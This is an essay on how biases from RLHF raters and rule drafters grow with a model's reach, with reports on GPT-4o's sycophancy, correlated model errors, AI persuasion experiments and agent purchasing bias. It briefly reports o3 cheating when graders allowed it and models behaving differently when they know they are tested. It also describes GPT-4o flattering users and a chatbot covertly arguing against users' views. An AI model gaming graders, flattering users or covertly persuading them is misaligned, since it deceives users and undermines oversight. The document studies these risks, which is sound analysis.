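Very capable models can evidently behave well in tests, but a low cheating rate doesn't show why. The late version of o3 also kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that larger models are more aware of being tested, which complicates the company's scores. Repeating the grader-gap test on finished models, after safety training, would be more informative.

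### When users' approval became a reward

A well-known ChatGPT failure involved human approval rather than code tests. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's published specification for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

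OpenAI's account, published that May, gives a likely cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

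The ratings came from users, not from a small group of contractors, so hiring more representative raters would not have addressed this particular problem. People can approve of an answer in the moment that they wouldn't want on reflection. (Those who click a thumb may also differ from those who don't.)

OpenAI's account does not show that GPT-4o reasoned about what earned approval. Training could have made agreeable answers more common without such reasoning, as in the earlier calculation of how a small bonus for agreement grows under a weak drift penalty. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval can override a developer's stated intent than that models seek reward. People also noticed the deviation and reversed it within days, which is easier with conspicuous flattery than with slightly too much deference.

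### Writing the intent down

Developers have a good reply to much of this. They can now write down their intent and train models to apply it, instead of leaving it implicit in thousands of labels. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

*An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture accompanying the RLHF Book, describes a constitution as an input to training rather than a statement of how the finished model behaves. In Anthropic's original method, a model revised its own answers using written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replaced human harmlessness labels. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of its safety rules and apply them before answering.

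For the tenants' letters, a developer could write a rule that each letter should state the tenant's legal rights plainly and set a deadline for repayment. A rater's preference for deferential letters would then matter much less, because the grading model would check each letter against the rule. If the rule turned out to be wrong, the developer could change a sentence instead of collecting 40,000 new labels. Outsiders could also read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of forty contractors.

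Training a model on a few intended qualities may improve its behaviour beyond the training examples. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, in realistic conversations. The improvements carried over to tests of behaviour outside the training data and persisted when people tried to undermine them. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning must teach a model to chase scores, though a model skilled at seeking reward would also do better on many tests.

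Written rules could limit the harm even from a reward-seeking model. If the grader applies the rules faithfully, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the intent, at least where it expects grading. But the grading model can have its own biases. Three AI judges in Jha's study agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, and the reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested had political leanings. A single grading model applies the same quirks to every answer, and a capable policy can learn them, whereas the individual quirks of forty raters partly cancel.

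### Whose intent the documents record

Pool bias can also move from the raters to the people who draft the rules. For example, the rule "Be respectful" doesn't specify whether a respectful letter to a landlord should be deferential. Drafters who have never rented a home might not notice this ambiguity. If they don't resolve it explicitly, they leave it to a grading model, whose interpretation of "respectful" comes from its own training.

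The evidence shows some public consultation but no transfer of authority to the public. According to the RLHF Book lecture, Anthropic drew its 2023 constitution from its own research, the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's own principles.

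In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. In both exercises, the company designed the process and decided what to do with the results.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure broad opinion. If the participants were a random sample, the result for an evenly split question would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the population's, compared with about 15 points for 40 raters. But a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute only about ten people, and the majority could outvote all ten when choosing principles.

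The drafters don't have to follow such a vote. In the Pell Grant example, the labels from ordinary comparisons couldn't show how much the grant mattered to the minority. A drafter who knew could write a rule requiring the chatbot to mention financial aid that a student might depend on, even if most students would skip that paragraph.

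## How reach and influence multiply a fixed bias

A model applies the same preference in every conversation, whether the preference came from raters or from the people who drafted its rules. The total damage depends on how many conversations there are, how much each one changes what people think or do, and how often the model makes the decision itself. The argument that consequences grow relies on these factors rising as models become more capable.

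### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users*). OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million at its developer conference in October 2025, and more than 900 million in early 2026. The company's recap of its September 2026 conference gives 1.2 billion weekly users in all. That figure may include users of OpenAI's other products, so ChatGPT itself may have grown a little less than twelvefold.

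If nothing else changed, twelve times as many users would mean twelve times the harm. To keep total harm steady, deviation would have had to fall by 92% in three years.

Use through other companies' software has grown even faster. According to Altman's figures, recorded in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, such software exchanged 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 6 billion in 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion, a 75-fold rise since 2023, while ChatGPT's users increased ninefold. Token counts overstate the growth in uses because newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. Even so, many people now receive a model's output through another company's product and may not know which model produced it.

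User growth has slowed. The number of users rose eightfold in the two years to October 2025 and by about half in the following year. When OpenAI passed a billion active users in August 2026, CTV News carried reports that the company had expected to get there sooner but had met stronger competition. The world has about 8 billion people, so the number of users can rise less than sevenfold from here. Any larger increase in use would have to come from people using models more often, or from software that uses them without a person asking each time.

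### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a million people each consult an adviser before a referendum, and each adviser changes their client's chance of voting yes by 1 percentage point. If all the advisers favour yes, they add 10,000 yes votes. If each adviser is equally likely to favour yes or no, independently of the others, most of the effects cancel and the net change is typically about 10 votes. With N people, the net effect of independent biases is typically about 1/√N as large as the effect of a shared bias of the same size.

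Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes. If the pushes on any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical average push, as a share of a common one, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ at only 0.1, this comes to 32%, or about 3,200 votes. A weak shared tendency therefore matters far more than a strong individual one. A market with few suppliers has a similar effect. If five equally popular chatbots had independent leanings, the typical net push would still be 1/√5, or 45%, of that from a single chatbot.

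Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is accurate. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, so each firm may do best by adopting it. But when both adopt it, their combined hires can be worse than if each had used its own evaluator, because the second firm takes the next name on the same ranking instead of getting an independent assessment of the applicants.

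The difference can be much larger for an applicant. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about 1 in 3,000 qualified applicants. If they use the same system, all five reject the same 1 in 5, even though the average error rate hasn't changed. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made these repeated failures more common. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

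There is some evidence that greater capability makes different models' errors more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

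Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they did so on 91%, their similarity score would be 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether they choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Goel and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and the trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

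These were publicly available models from early 2025 or before, answering questions with one correct answer, so the result may not hold for questions of taste. If it does, a smaller share of a bias will cancel out across developers as models improve, even if no single model becomes more biased.

For political opinions, later training seems to push different models towards similar positions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave American survey questions to three models from different developers, before and after instruction tuning. On a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06, the untuned models ranged from near the centre to −1.73, while all three tuned versions scored about −2.75. This makes later training a more likely source of the Democratic lean than pretraining, at least for these models, but it doesn't isolate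 the raters' influence.

### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how much an AI model can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, the models moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters moved it by 8, although they had picked the topics and been paid for eight hours of preparation.

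The models' advantage came mainly from producing more text. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In the fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

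Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference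 as small as the covert one.

The two experiments agree about open persuasion, which works well when people sit through it. They differ from most of the evidence on unintended influence, which is weaker:

| Study | What the chatbot did | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly for a set position | About 13 points, later 2 |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly, once | 21 points |
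| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | 1 point |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Argued one side on instruction | Over 10 points more than without instruction |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Discussed a policy without instruction | None detected |

A slant from a rater pool resembles the covert chatbot much more than the open one, because it appears only when a relevant topic comes up and the model isn't trying to win. But the covert chatbot pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions, whereas a rater pool's slant pushes everybody the same way. The covert chatbot also dealt with a single policy, while a slant can affect every subject a user raises, including ones on which the user has no opinion yet. PsyPost describes an experiment in which chatbots with hidden partisan instructions shifted opinions on obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900. The researchers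 chose those topics because few people would have firm views on them.

The uninstructed conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues tested are closer still, since they used the models' own leanings. The researchers could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. *Hidden Persuaders*, an earlier experiment by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), found a larger effect. American voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three models, none instructed to persuade. After five exchanges, support for Biden was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than in a control group that only wrote down its thoughts. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that even ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can influence readers' opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, by Wise,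 Zhou and colleagues (2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending, and framing the discussion around particular values changed their choices.

Whether a model's influence grows with its capability depends on the kind of influence. Models have clearly become better at deliberate persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in a test with 19,145 people that recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though some models were much more persuasive than others. But a model with an unintended slant may never use that ability. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who could win £97 chose how much they would give to a charity. Getting advice from ChatGPT had no overall effect on their decisions, nor did talking to another person,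 but a model instructed to raise money did increase donations.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if models were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we should see the results, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than influence in experiments. The usual obstacle is getting people to listen. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that people already consult every day, but it can't make them listen to a political argument.

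### What one point is worth

Even a shift of 1 percentage point would be substantial if everyone moved in the same direction. Among 1.2 billion people, it would change 12 million minds. In an election with 100 million voters, half of whom use slanted chatbots, 500,000 people would switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by a million votes, or 1 percentage point. That is enough to decide a close election, although many other factors, such as the weather, can also do so.

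Eight weeks may also be too short to show the full effect of a permanent slant. In the results from Hackenburg and colleagues, opinion change faded by about 4.4% a week on average. If new influence arrives steadily and old influence fades at that rate, the total eventually levels off, and after eight weeks it has reached about 30% of its final level. A 1-point shift at eight weeks would then grow to about 3 points. This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to forget fastest at first, so the effect would already be closer to its limit after eight weeks. The estimate also assumes that covert argument has some effect, which may not be true.

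These calculations also assume that nobody reacts against the bias. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, some Trump supporters noticed the models' bias and supported him more firmly. An obvious bias may therefore persuade fewer people than a slight one.

### When the model makes the choice

When a model decides on someone's behalf, its bias can take effect without anyone accepting its output first. Suppose the assistant for tenants drafts 2% of its letters too deferentially, and tenants who read the drafts correct three quarters of these. Then 0.5% of the letters do damage. If the same assistant later deals with landlords without anyone checking its letters, the full 2% do damage. The harm is four times as large, although the model and the number of letters are the same.

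Delegation can also turn a slight preference into a complete one. A shopper who reads a more favorable description of one kettle may still buy the other, but an agent that always buys the kettle with the higher score will choose the same one every time, however small the difference. If raters slightly preferred answers that mentioned well-known brands, a chatbot might mention those brands a few more times. If a million shopping agents had the same bias, a smaller manufacturer could lose nearly all of those sales.

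For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues measured preferences of this kind in AI models' purchases from a mock online shop, varying where each product appeared, what it cost and how the shop labelled it. All the models they tested favoured products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. If shoppers used a mix of these models, the column preferences would partly cancel out, but sellers in the top row would still benefit from every model.

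Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested language models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. *LLMs Love Python* (2025), by Lukas Twist and colleagues, found that models often started coding projects in Python even where it was a poor choice. In 83% of such tasks, they used a different language from the one they had recommended. A user who asked only for advice would have got a better choice of language than one who handed over the work.

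None of these studies traces a preference to raters. The CV-matching models were search tools rather than chat assistants, so their bias probably came from elsewhere. The studies do show that models' preferences carry over into their choices, and that the choices can be worse than the advice. We still lack a count of how many decisions people now leave to models without checking them. OpenAI said in early 2026 that its coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the code people read.

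### The case of "delve"

The word "delve" is a rare case where a possible quirk of raters can be traced into wider use. ChatGPT used the word far more than most people do. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that the habit came from raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in formal English. Researchers later found the word spreading through scientific papers and then through speech. The link from raters to ChatGPT is the weakest of the three in this account.

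Nobody has shown that raters in Africa caused ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve". OpenAI hasn't said who rated the answers for those models, and the largest groups in its small survey of InstructGPT raters were Filipino and Bangladeshi. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward compared models and found evidence consistent with RLHF contributing to the overuse. But when they asked people to judge texts, the participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other overused words, so "delve" is an awkward example of a model learning what raters like.

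The link from models to writing is strong. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 14 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT Usage in Academic Writing through Excess Vocabulary* (2024) and found "delves" about 25 times as often in 2024 as earlier trends predicted. Many other words associated with ChatGPT also became more common, and they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 10% of that year's abstracts. Models presumably wrote or edited most of the text containing these extra words, so the increase shows how far the models' style has spread rather than any change in the authors themselves.

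*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, analysed a very large collection of academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use "delve" and several other words common in ChatGPT's writing more often. Some may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Others may have picked the words up from papers or colleagues, without using a chatbot themselves.

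If people did pick up the words from a model, its quirk changed how they speak without any attempt to persuade them, whether or not the quirk came from raters. However, a favourite word is harmless, people have little reason to resist it, and it is unusually easy to count. A slightly stronger preference for deference could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not detect it.

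### When the next raters have used the last model

This kind of influence could eventually reach the labels, most directly if raters ask a model for help. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a text-summarising task. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer raters may use a model for it, but a tired rater could still paste both answers into a chatbot.

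Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and 30% of all raters secretly copy the choice of a model that always picks A. The share of labels for A rises from 60% to 72%:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

The chance that two raters agree rises from 52% to 60%. A developer might conclude that the instructions are clearer or the raters are better, when the raters' tastes haven't changed and the labels now record them less accurately.

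Copying alone has this effect once and then stops, unless more raters start doing it. Real changes of mind would build up over generations of models. If each generation won over 30% of the people who still preferred B, their share would fall from 40% to 28%, then 20%, then 14%, and agreement would reach 76%. The covert-argument result in the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests a much slower process. At 1 point per generation, the minority would still be 37% after three generations. The minority could also grow if people react against a model's views, as some of the Trump supporters did.

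Developers have already replaced some raters with AI judges, which can create the same loop without changing anybody's mind. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that a strong model gained less from a weaker model's labels when the two made similar mistakes. A panel of AI judges may therefore agree with each other more than a panel of people would, but correct fewer errors.

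The loop also makes pool bias harder to measure, because a model can change the preferences of the people it affects until they match the raters'. Tenants who read enough deferential letters may come to think a firm one is rude. The model's measured deviation would then fall to zero, even as tenants kept losing their deposits. Developers could guard against this by recording what people wanted before they used the model, and by checking outcomes, such as whether tenants got their deposits back, as well as opinions. However, some changes of mind are improvements, and a record of old preferences can't distinguish them from the rest.

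### Choosing another model

Users can switch to a different model or tell the one they have what they want. Switching helps less if most models lean the same way. Aldahoul and colleagues took real political questions that people had put to older ChatGPT models and gave them to five models from other developers. Three AI judges then classified 883 sets of answers. For each model, the researchers subtracted the share of conservative answers from the share of liberal ones:

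| Model | Liberal minus conservative answers |
|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT models | 6 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 18 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24 points |

The judges often disagreed, and they may share the leanings they were judging. Most answers from every model were neutral, so a user who switches will usually notice little difference. Grok leaned conservative on some subjects, such as war and surveillance, and offered a real alternative there. But on average, a user who left ChatGPT to escape a liberal lean would have found a slightly or considerably stronger one.

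Developers have more control than users do. GPT-4's original answers had a net liberal lean of 2 points, compared with 9 for the older GPT-3.5. Potter and colleagues also reduced the lean of two Llama models by adjusting their internal activity directly. They found that some people would rather argue with a model that had opinions than use a neutral one. Personal instructions can satisfy those users but have the same limits as the tone setting on the tenants' assistant.

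A model's benefits also multiply as it gains users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that inexpensive, skilled persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and that conversations full of facts could leave voters better informed if the facts are right. But growing benefits can't always make up for a shared slant when the outcome depends on many people's combined choices. A slant in the answers given to a hundred million voters may decide an election even if each voter gets a slightly more useful answer. Similarly, five employers who screen applicants with the same model may each save money but all reject the same qualified person.
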